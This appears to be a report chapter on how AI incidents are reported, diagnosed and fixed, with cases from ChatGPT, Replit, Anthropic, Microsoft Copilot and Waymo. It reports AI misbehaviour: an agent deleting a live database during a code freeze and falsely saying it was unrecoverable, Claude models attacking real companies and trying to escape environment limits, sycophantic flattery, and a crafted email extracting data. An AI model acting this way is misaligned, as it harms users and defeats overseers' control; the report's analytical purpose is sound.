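Three of the five duties apply only to developers of very large models, but smaller models can also do serious harm. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They argue that the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk from an agent, and that the agent's autonomy, its tools and where it operates would be better criteria.

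Some proposals would also extend reporting duties to the whole supply chain. If only developers have to report, an incident will go unreported when it happens at a company running an open model on its own machines. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) similarly proposes collecting reports from both developers and downstream users, and suggests that a government could start small and expand the system over time. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, favour a common standard for government, industry and non-profit organisations.

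A wider reporting duty would cover many small companies with no safety staff, and their poor reports could make the useful ones hard to find. Matias and Zhang therefore recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier and standards for what a report should contain. For the warehouse robot, the operating company could send a short notice with the time, the place and the robot's serial number, and the developer could add the software version and the sensor log. The operating company wouldn't have to diagnose a model it can't inspect, and the developer would learn about the worker in the aisle.

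## From failure to cause to fix in chatbots and software agents

Once a developer hears about a failure, it still has to find the cause and fix it. This can be harder with a language model than with a robot's brakes, because the same request may succeed nine times and fail the tenth, and the model's own explanation of what it did may be wrong.

### Six steps after a failure

Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI agent to cancel a duplicate booking, and the agent cancels all three of the customer's bookings. The company first limits the damage by removing the agent's ability to cancel anything.

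Next, staff should preserve the evidence by copying the trace and the booking records before they restore the bookings, because the repair will overwrite the state the agent left. Ezell and colleagues would also keep the exact version of the model and the software around it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

Engineers then try to reproduce the failure on a copy of the booking system, which can take many replays. If the agent makes this mistake in one replay out of 20, ten replays will all go well about 60 per cent of the time, since $0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$. The engineers need 59 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

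The fourth step is to separate the possible causes, which Ezell and colleagues sort into three groups:

- System factors are in place before the agent receives a task. They include the training data and feedback, the training method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular task, such as an ambiguous request, a tool with too much access or a misleading web page.
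- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. The travel agent may have overlooked a booking (observation), mistaken it for a duplicate (understanding), chosen "cancel all" because it was quicker (decision-making), or chosen the right booking and sent the wrong number (action execution). These terms describe behaviour and don't assume that an agent thinks as people do.

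Each group of factors needs different evidence. Change logs and scaffolding logs help test system factors, while the user's request and the tool's records help test contextual ones. The model's written reasoning can provide evidence about all three, but it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

The framework draws on methods for studying human error, including one from aviation that has a level for organisational influences. The framework itself has no separate group for these influences, so investigators should add one. In the travel company's case, the group would include the decisions to give the agent unlimited power to cancel and to approve a release test in which no customer had more than one booking.

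Engineers can compare these explanations by changing one thing at a time and replaying the task. Here are invented results.

| What the engineers changed | Wrong cancellations in 200 replays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Clearer request from the customer | 20 |
| Newer model | 11 |
| Booking list with dates and destinations | 3 |
| Agent can cancel only one booking without approval | 2 |

The clearer request may have made no difference, because the gap between 20 and 24 could be chance. The newer model probably helps. The fuller booking list nearly removes the mistake, which suggests that the agent could not tell the bookings apart. With the new permission, the agent may still try to cancel everything, but the booking system stops it. The agent can still cancel one wrong booking, which accounts for the two remaining failures.

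The company then chooses a fix and turns the replay into a regression test. The old version has to fail the test, or a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fix worked. The test should also vary the names, dates and number of bookings, to check that the fix works beyond the original customer's case.

Outsiders can seldom trace a failure this far. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, the flaw that let a crafted email extract private data from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The scaffolding failed to filter the email, and Copilot could read an inbox that strangers can send email to. But public advisories don't show whether the model failed to recognise the hidden command as an attacker's, or recognised it and complied anyway. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but without the logs and the details of the patch, outsiders can't judge how much risk remains.

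### Fast fixes and far-reaching fixes

The times in this table are rough, and assume that the developer already knows what to change.

| Fix | Time to release | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Minutes to hours | Every conversation that uses those instructions | The model may not follow them |
| Add a filter | Hours for a simple rule, longer for a trained classifier | All traffic that passes through it | False alarms, and failures that look normal |
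| Change permissions | Minutes to days | One tool or one company's deployment | Every operator has to make the change |
| Retrain the model | Hours to months | Every use of the new version | Can change other behaviour |
| Withdraw the version | Minutes to a day or so | Everyone who uses it | Also removes what worked |

Changing a chatbot's instructions is quick but easy to get wrong. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok then brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

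Filters can be just as uneven. Anthropic tested one from its coding product on the records of three intrusions it found in July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The filter, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66 per cent of one model's actions and 55 per cent of another's, but only 7 per cent of the third's, possibly because that run closely resembled a normal exercise. In a few reruns, the first model often responded to a block by trying something similar.

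Developers often need two fixes, one to stop the harm quickly and another to remove its cause. OpenAI made both after a faulty update to ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

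| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes its first account |
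| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its second, longer account |

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

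A simple model shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users rate them at 0.5 and 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average of the two scores.

| Weight given to users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, before the update | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 30%, after either of two changes | 0.71 | 0.69 |
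| 40%, after both | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With either change alone, the frank answer still scores higher, so engineers who test the changes separately find nothing wrong. The frank answer scores lower once the ratings have more than a third of the weight.

OpenAI's checks before release gave mostly favourable results for the update. Its automated tests of behaviour looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred, and usage patterns. If people reward flattery, a model trained partly on their ratings will also do well in a test based on their ratings, so the test could fail to detect the flattery.

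The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

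OpenAI released the update because its data showed that users liked it, despite a safety concern that nobody had measured. It has since called this the wrong decision. This is the clearest case of approval data outweighing a safety warning, although the warning was vague enough that many companies would have made the same choice.

OpenAI changed the instructions about three days after the release began and had restored the old version within about five days. It could move fast because it had a working earlier version and didn't need to know the cause before going back. But the rollback removed only the faulty version, not the training and review process that had produced it and could have produced another.

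The two accounts differ in how much another developer could learn from them. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Only the second described the testers' doubts and the decision to overrule them. Willison (2025), who had called the first relatively thin, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

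In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update. (It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.) OpenAI made these commitments three days after the rollback, so they can't show how it behaved the next time users liked a model that worried its testers.

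### The deleted database at Replit

Replit runs a platform on which customers build software by telling an agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent reportedly deleted the live database of one customer, the software investor Jason Lemkin. This happened during a code freeze, and Lemkin had said repeatedly that nobody was to change the software. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered.

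Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun separating customers' development databases from their live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code, and pointed out that customers could restore a project from backups.

Separating the databases was a better fix than adding another instruction, because the agent had already failed to follow several. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets the customer's instructions. The planning mode applies the same kind of restriction to code. If data is still deleted, backups can make it recoverable. Replit could take all these measures without finding out why the model had violated the freeze, which helps explain how the company responded so quickly.

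But Replit could protect only its own customers, and an OpenAI coding agent has reportedly done similar damage twice since. Ezell and colleagues also mention an earlier case, from 2024, in which an agent left its user's computer unusable after the user had given it remote access.

These cases suggest that agents on other platforms still had more power to destroy data than their tasks required. They don't show whether such deletions have become more or less common per task, and they don't establish a common cause. Kumar and colleagues didn't analyze the access that agents' tools had, because their records covered it too poorly.

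### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

Replit could fix its fault without a full diagnosis, but a developer that plans to retrain a model needs to know what went wrong. The intrusions that Anthropic found in July 2026 show how easily a first diagnosis can mislead. The instructions in those tests said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. On 30 July, six days after finding the three cases, Anthropic described them as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.)

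Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, also identified two faults in the model. Anthropic set out the evidence for them on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It called one fault biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

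The first diagnosis had relied heavily on the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. For the second, Anthropic's researchers used resampling, in which they reran a model from a chosen point in the record with different evidence and checked whether its actions changed.

| Model | What it did in the test | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package on a public registry | Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it |
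| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | In most reruns it carried on |

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it sooner. Another reason to doubt this explanation is that separate copies of the model were much more likely to identify a real system when researchers showed them single results from the test without the earlier context. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself in the third case, but after the reruns it thinks this may have been luck.

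The three cases need different fixes. Clear limits in the instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state which systems are off limits, and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone has left the connection open, a model can find out that the old wording is false, but the new wording still applies. Clearer instructions may not be enough for Mythos 5.

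The July diagnosis was more incomplete than false. Anthropic still believes that the intrusions would not have happened if the tests had been properly sealed, but fixing only the test environment would have left the model's behaviour unaddressed. When Anthropic later gave Mythos 5 simulated programming tasks unrelated to security, the model tried to get past the limits of its environment in about 60 per cent of runs. This suggests a problem that sealing the security tests would not fix.

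Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in the model's training and found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that it now regrets. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible, and a model earns a reward on them only by accepting failure instead of getting around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable but which did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between training runs.

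A later experiment suggests that the choice left Mythos 5 with more biased reasoning. Researchers took a model halfway through training, continued training it on a wider set of such tasks, and scored its biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The decision resembles OpenAI's a year earlier, because both companies had a weak warning about behaviour and strong evidence that people preferred the product. Anthropic's warning was harder to recognise, since it fell within normal variation, and the more usable version also had other changes to its rewards.

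Anthropic says its first analysis was limited partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* describes a wider problem: the company with the best access to the evidence is also under commercial and reputational pressure to offer a coherent story early. The company can still report early if it labels its explanation of the cause as provisional and says which evidence could change it.

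*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action alone can't prove that a model is misaligned, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has largely turned up benign explanations. Outside investigators could help determine whether a model is misaligned. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the ability to run the models and analyse the training data. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access for an initial eight weeks.

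### How often developers act

These three companies all changed something, but their cases are well known partly because they did. The broadest evidence on what usually happens comes from *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), which used one news article for each of 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. A language model listed every response to the incident reported in each article, and found at least one for 6,902 entries.

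The model then gave each entry up to five labels from a list of 32 kinds of response. MIT researchers had drawn up 23 of these from published advice on reducing AI risk. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine from the articles, including lawsuits, compensation and denial. The table shows how common some of the responses were among the 6,893 entries that the model labelled successfully. Each range gives the lowest and highest figures among the three databases.

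| Response in the article | Share of labelled entries |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 19.5–25.2% |
| Payments or limits on sales | 12.6–15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or refusal to act | 3.3–4.4% |

The labels are reasonably consistent. Two people labelled 300 entries without seeing the model's choices, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. The lists of responses are less reliable. In a check of 375 extracted statements, a second model judged 87 per cent faithful to the article. Most of the others omitted a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim, so a company's claim that it had fixed a fault could be recorded as fact.

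The percentages leave out the 2,803 entries with no response, some of which were articles that described no AI incident. The same incident can appear in more than one database. Many of the responses came from a court or regulator, and nobody checked whether companies did what they had announced. The data therefore don't show that developers restrict a fifth of the systems that fail.

News coverage also distorts the picture of what companies do, because lawsuits are public but engineers usually retrain a model or tighten a permission without telling anyone. Denial is probably more common than the table shows, because a company that says nothing rarely makes the news. For the AI Incident Database, the team used the first article linked to each incident, which often appears before any lasting fix. For example, an article from 28 April 2025 could have covered ChatGPT's rollback, but not the changes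 to release rules that OpenAI announced on 2 May.

The study is therefore weak evidence of how often developers remove the cause of a failure, though it is good evidence of which responses become public. To measure how often they do, a developer would have to publish how many failures it had confirmed, how many had led to a released fix, and how long the rest had gone unfixed.

### Reasons to act and reasons to wait

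Developers have the strongest reasons to fix a failure when many customers can see it and it is easy to undo. ChatGPT's flattery met both conditions. Replit's customers had little reason to trust a platform that might erase their work, so making it safer also protected Replit's sales.

A regulator can press a company to fix a failure when customers don't. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data and gave the company 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and then restored the service, while maintaining that it complied with the law.

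Companies have weaker incentives to fix a fault when it makes a product more pleasant or more useful. The fix can quickly lower ratings or draw complaints, while the harm it prevents might never have happened. Both OpenAI and Anthropic chose the more popular version before they understood its faults. Each now says it would decide differently, but both will face the same trade-off with every new model.

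Besides the legal risk of keeping a frank record, investigations are slow and expensive, and even a developer that wants to act can fall behind its own capability work. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to decide whether each flag was correct. When Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month to catch up, it found problems in more than a tenth of the environments in use. It later found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

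## Checking whether a fix worked: driverless cars and school buses

A company that releases a fix still has to show that the fix works in real use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has faced this problem since autumn 2025, when its cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin. Every US state forbids passing a school bus whose stop arm (a folding sign on the side of the bus) is out, because children may be crossing the road.

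### Fifty-six days to a fix

Most of the 2025 dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that Waymo completed.

| Date | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the software release that it later blames | – |
| 22 September | A car slows for a school bus, then drives on | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry | 25 |
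| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule | 38 |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the fix | 44 |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing it | 56 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles | 79 |
| 12 January 2026 | A car in Austin passes a bus on a remote worker's answer | 112 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate | 410 |

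The loop time to release was 56 days, close to the 52 days in the invented warehouse example. Waymo installed the fix across its fleet in 12 days, while the faulty release had taken about four weeks. The recall changed nothing on the road because Waymo owns all the cars and had already updated them. The loop to proof is still open after more than 400 days.

Waymo's software has features that stop its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed one of its own cars as an obstruction when it had stopped for a school bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. The fix makes waiting for the bus take precedence over clearing the way.

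This diagnosis probably doesn't explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between 25 September and 14 November. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the school district recorded 19 violations from the first day of school, 19 August, to 14 November. So at least seven violations are not among Waymo's 12, and they may have had another cause that the fix did not address.

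### A television station and 519 buses

NHTSA learned of the problem from a television report. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that WXIA-TV in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the file that opened the inquiry, lists one media report and no manufacturer reports. The crash-reporting order didn't require Waymo to report the incident because the car hit nothing. By contrast, when a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day.

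Waymo's own monitoring had also detected the 22 September event, and by October its engineers were studying a rise in such events. Waymo therefore has some internal measure of how often its cars pass stopped buses, but it has not published the figures.

The best public record comes from Austin. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. Software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company check the clips, and the district's police review them before sending the car's owner a citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo paid each ticket on time, so it knew about the violations.

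Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Atlanta's reports depend on somebody seeing the car. A city with no cameras and no complaints may have as many violations as Austin.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin to pick up children. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of the incident by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't regulate companies.

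The car sent Waymo's remote-assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car then drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, one of them following the Waymo. None of them hit anybody.

This doesn't look like the fault that Waymo had fixed in November. The software stopped the car and sent a sensible question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. If that answer was the cause, retraining the driving software would not prevent a repeat. Suppose Waymo's cars send staff 500 such questions a week and staff get 1 per cent wrong. Five cars a week would then pass a school bus even though the software was working as designed.

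The worker may not be solely to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't describe what the worker could see. A small or delayed picture could have hidden the lights, or the worker may have had too little time. Waymo also designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past a bus. Waymo could require a second person to agree, or it could keep the car stopped until the bus's stop arm folds in.

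A regression test for this failure has to include the remote staff. Waymo could slip recorded scenes of school buses into the staff's normal queue and count the wrong answers. By the $3/n$ rule, it would need 300 correct answers in a row to show that the error rate is below 1 per cent. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, before the January incident, asked Waymo for the criteria its software or remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

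### Did violations fall in Austin?

Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. On 20 November the district replied that five more violations had followed, and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours. Waymo refused. On 5 December, 18 days after it finished installing the fix, the company said it considered the changes sufficient and that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

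Public data could not have shown that so early. At the earlier rate of about 1.5 violations a week, Austin could have expected about three in those 18 days, allowing for Thanksgiving. The district had issued one more citation, its 20th, by 1 December, according to The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. Even if the fix had done nothing, there was about a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one violation. Waymo may have had better evidence from its own logs.

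The district and Waymo also staged a test in early December. The district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed. A car park test is good for checking whether the software recognises each make's lights, but it has no through traffic and may never involve the remote staff.

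By March 2026 the total had reached 25. How much the rate fell depends on whether the "after" period starts when Waymo began installing the fix or when it finished. The table assumes that three of the weeks after the fix were holidays.

| Start of the "after" period | Violations before | Violations after | School weeks before and after | Change in weekly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November, installation begins | 14 | 11 | 11 and 15 | About 40% lower |
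| 17 November, installation complete | 19 | 6 | 13 and 13 | About 70% lower |

With the later date, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the fix had done nothing, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 6 would occur about 1.5% of the time. With the earlier date, chance could easily explain the difference. The results differ because of the five violations between 5 and 14 November, when some cars had the fix and others didn't. Waymo can settle this by looking up which version each car was running, which the district's tickets don't record. NHTSA has asked for that information.

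So the fix probably helped in Austin, but it clearly didn't end the violations. Waymo said much the same in January, when it told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement".

### What "most incidents came after the fix" can mean

NHTSA's new inquiry is a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, which examines whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A majority of incidents can come after a fix that works fairly well, so their timing alone doesn't show that the fix failed.

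A proper comparison needs three numbers for each period. Let $x$ be the number of known illegal passes, $E$ the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus, and $d$ the share of illegal passes that somebody detected. With $b$ for before and $a$ for after, the ratio of the true rates is

$$R=\frac{x_a}{x_b}\times\frac{E_b}{E_a}\times\frac{d_b}{d_a}$$

If $R$ is below 1, the cars have improved. Suppose that NHTSA had found 100 incidents, 40 before the fix and 60 after it.

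| Invented assumption, added to those above it | $R$ | Change in the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods are alike | 1.5 | 50% higher |
| 9 school weeks before the fix, 36 after | 0.375 | 62% lower |
| Cars meet twice as many buses each week | 0.19 | 81% lower |
| Observers catch 60% of passes instead of 30% | 0.09 | 91% lower |

The direction of each adjustment is plausible. The nine weeks run from mid-September, when the faulty release had spread, to 17 November. The fleet has also grown. NHTSA put it at about 2,000 cars in October 2025, while *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the new query covers 2,895 cars, only about three quarters of those Waymo owns. After months of news coverage, parents and bus drivers are also more likely to film a Waymo.

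The adjustment could also go the other way. NHTSA asked Waymo for three years of records, so the "before" incidents may be spread over far more than nine weeks. If the 40 incidents in the example came from a full school year, the weekly rate rose by half after the fix.

Outsiders can't do this calculation because they lack the numbers. NHTSA's filing marks the total count as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA also asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, which would supply $E$, but the answer isn't public. Nobody knows $d$ for anywhere outside Austin.

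Mileage is a poor substitute for $E$, since a car driving at midnight in July adds miles but meets no school buses. The mileage is also uncertain. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn. At that rate, it would have driven more than 190 million by June 2026. Curry, in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, gives 170 million at about that time, which is probably an older total.

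### No citations since March

Waymo responded to the new inquiry that it had made significant improvements and "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check this. If true, it is better evidence than anything the company said in 2025.

Between the fix and early March, Austin issued about six citations in 13 school weeks. At that rate, it would have issued about nine more in the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and early November, and the chance of it issuing none would be about 1 in 10,000. Something in Austin probably improved, provided that the district's cameras still work as before and Waymo's cars still meet as many buses.

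The statement doesn't identify what changed. Waymo may have improved the software again, retrained its remote staff or sent its cars along streets with fewer buses. Each would give us reason to expect different results in the next city it enters. A lack of citations is also much weaker evidence of a fix in cities whose school buses don't have cameras.

Both NHTSA's finding and Waymo's statement can be true. Only six of Austin's 25 violations came after the fix, so the majority NHTSA found can't come from those violations alone. It must include incidents from other cities or from Waymo's own records. Many of those may never have led to a citation, or may date from before March.

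### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo's claim to do better than people around school buses depends on the same missing number, how often its cars met a stopped bus. About 8,000 drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses between mid-August and 10 February, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*. Waymo's violations were about 0.3 per cent of that total. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they accounted for more than 0.3 per cent of all the times a vehicle met a stopped bus in Austin. Koopman's back-of-the-envelope estimate is that they did perhaps ten times worse, which would put their share of those encounters at about 0.03 per cent.

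The district's police instead compare Waymo with people who have been ticketed. About 98 per cent of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one driver does. Still, Waymo's violations continued for months even though it can change the behaviour of every car it owns, while a person who gets a $300 ticket can change only their own driving.

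### The fleet's overall crash record

A fleet can handle school buses badly and still be safer overall than human drivers. Waymo says its cars have 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Michigan Public reports that independent analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer.

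Comparisons like this use crashes per mile for Waymo and for human drivers, so they depend on how well the two groups match. City streets have more pedestrians than freeways, and people often don't report minor crashes, so the human rate can come out too low. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, but they are much rarer, which makes the percentage less certain. Such errors would have to be large to explain a gap of about 90 per cent.

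Koopman objects that, if the school-bus violations were new in autumn 2025, millions of safe miles on earlier software versions did not show how the new version would behave. One bad update can make a particular situation more dangerous without visibly changing the fleet's average safety record.

Crash records also can't show whether the cars are safe around school buses. According to NHTSA, 36 children near US school buses were struck and killed by other vehicles from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so there is one such death per more than 800 billion miles. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would take about 8,000 years to drive that far. In the meantime, illegal passes can be counted as near misses.

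Waymo's overall record does bear on whether it should have stopped driving during school runs. The district wanted the company's cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Many passengers would presumably have taken human-driven cars instead, and if Waymo's figures are right, those cars injure pedestrians far more often. A reader of Koopman's article argued similarly that fewer deaths overall might justify doing worse in rare situations.

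But Waymo had options besides stopping and carrying on as before. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using the online apps that track school buses to keep the cars away from them. Either would have reduced the danger to children while keeping most of the benefit. Waymo responded differently in 2026, when its cars had trouble with freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA, it restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. In November it recalled 4,488 cars after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it is keeping them off freeways until it has a final fix (Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

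### Driverless trucks and delivery robots

The same check is harder for outsiders to do on driverless trucks. Anyone can use NHTSA's public files to count a truck operator's crashes before and after an update, but without the mileage or fleet size, a drop might only mean that the operator was running fewer trucks.

A city could help supply the missing exposure data for delivery robots. The Serve Robotics robot that crashed into a Chicago bus shelter in March 2026 reportedly failed to detect the glass. To check a fix, Serve would need to know how often its robots pass glass shelters. It could work this out by comparing the robots' position logs with the city's map of bus stops. Suppose robots without the fix hit a shelter once in every 50,000 passes. Serve would need 150,000 passes without a crash to show that the rate had fallen. At 2,000 passes a day, that would take 75 days. A city that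 licenses such robots could require companies to publish the number of crashes and passes as a condition of the permit.

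## Releasing gradually, rolling back and pausing

Safety can keep up with capability if the safety loop gets faster or if developers delay capability updates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to catch up. Companies make a similar choice on a smaller scale when they decide how many customers should get an update at once.

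### Seventy-two versions in fifteen days

Cursor can release a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours. At that rate, up to 72 versions ($15\times 24/5$) could go into service within the 15 days that California gives frontier developers to report a critical safety incident. By the time an official reads such a report, the version that failed may have been out of use for two weeks. An outside reviewer who needs days for each version could not review them all.

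Frequent releases also leave developers with little evidence about any one version. To show that a version deletes a database in fewer than one in a million tasks, a developer would need to see it complete 3 million tasks without a deletion, which would take five hours at 600,000 tasks an hour.

The 72 versions don't necessarily put safety 72 steps behind, because many may barely differ and a safety fix can go out by the same five-hour route. But a fast route shortens only the release step. In the warehouse timetable, release took 14 of the 52 days. If it took five hours, the loop would still last about 38 days, because people would still have to notice the late braking, report it, find the cause and build a test. In that time, a team releasing every five hours could ship 182 versions with the fault.

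### What stops a bad release

A developer can limit the harm from a bad version before anyone understands what is wrong with it. The table shows how new warehouse software moves from testing into service. The company should set the thresholds before the release, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result.

| Control | What it does | Signal that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Keep the version out of service | The version fails a test, or somebody skipped one |
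| Limits on place and task | Confine the version to one zone at low speed | Every new version starts this way; engineers lift the limits after a set number of hours without a failure |
| Trial on a small share | Runs the new version on 20 robots and the old one on the other 180 | The new version has more close passes than the company allowed for, which ends the trial |
| Automatic rollback | Returns robots to the old version without waiting for a person | A monitored rate crosses its threshold |
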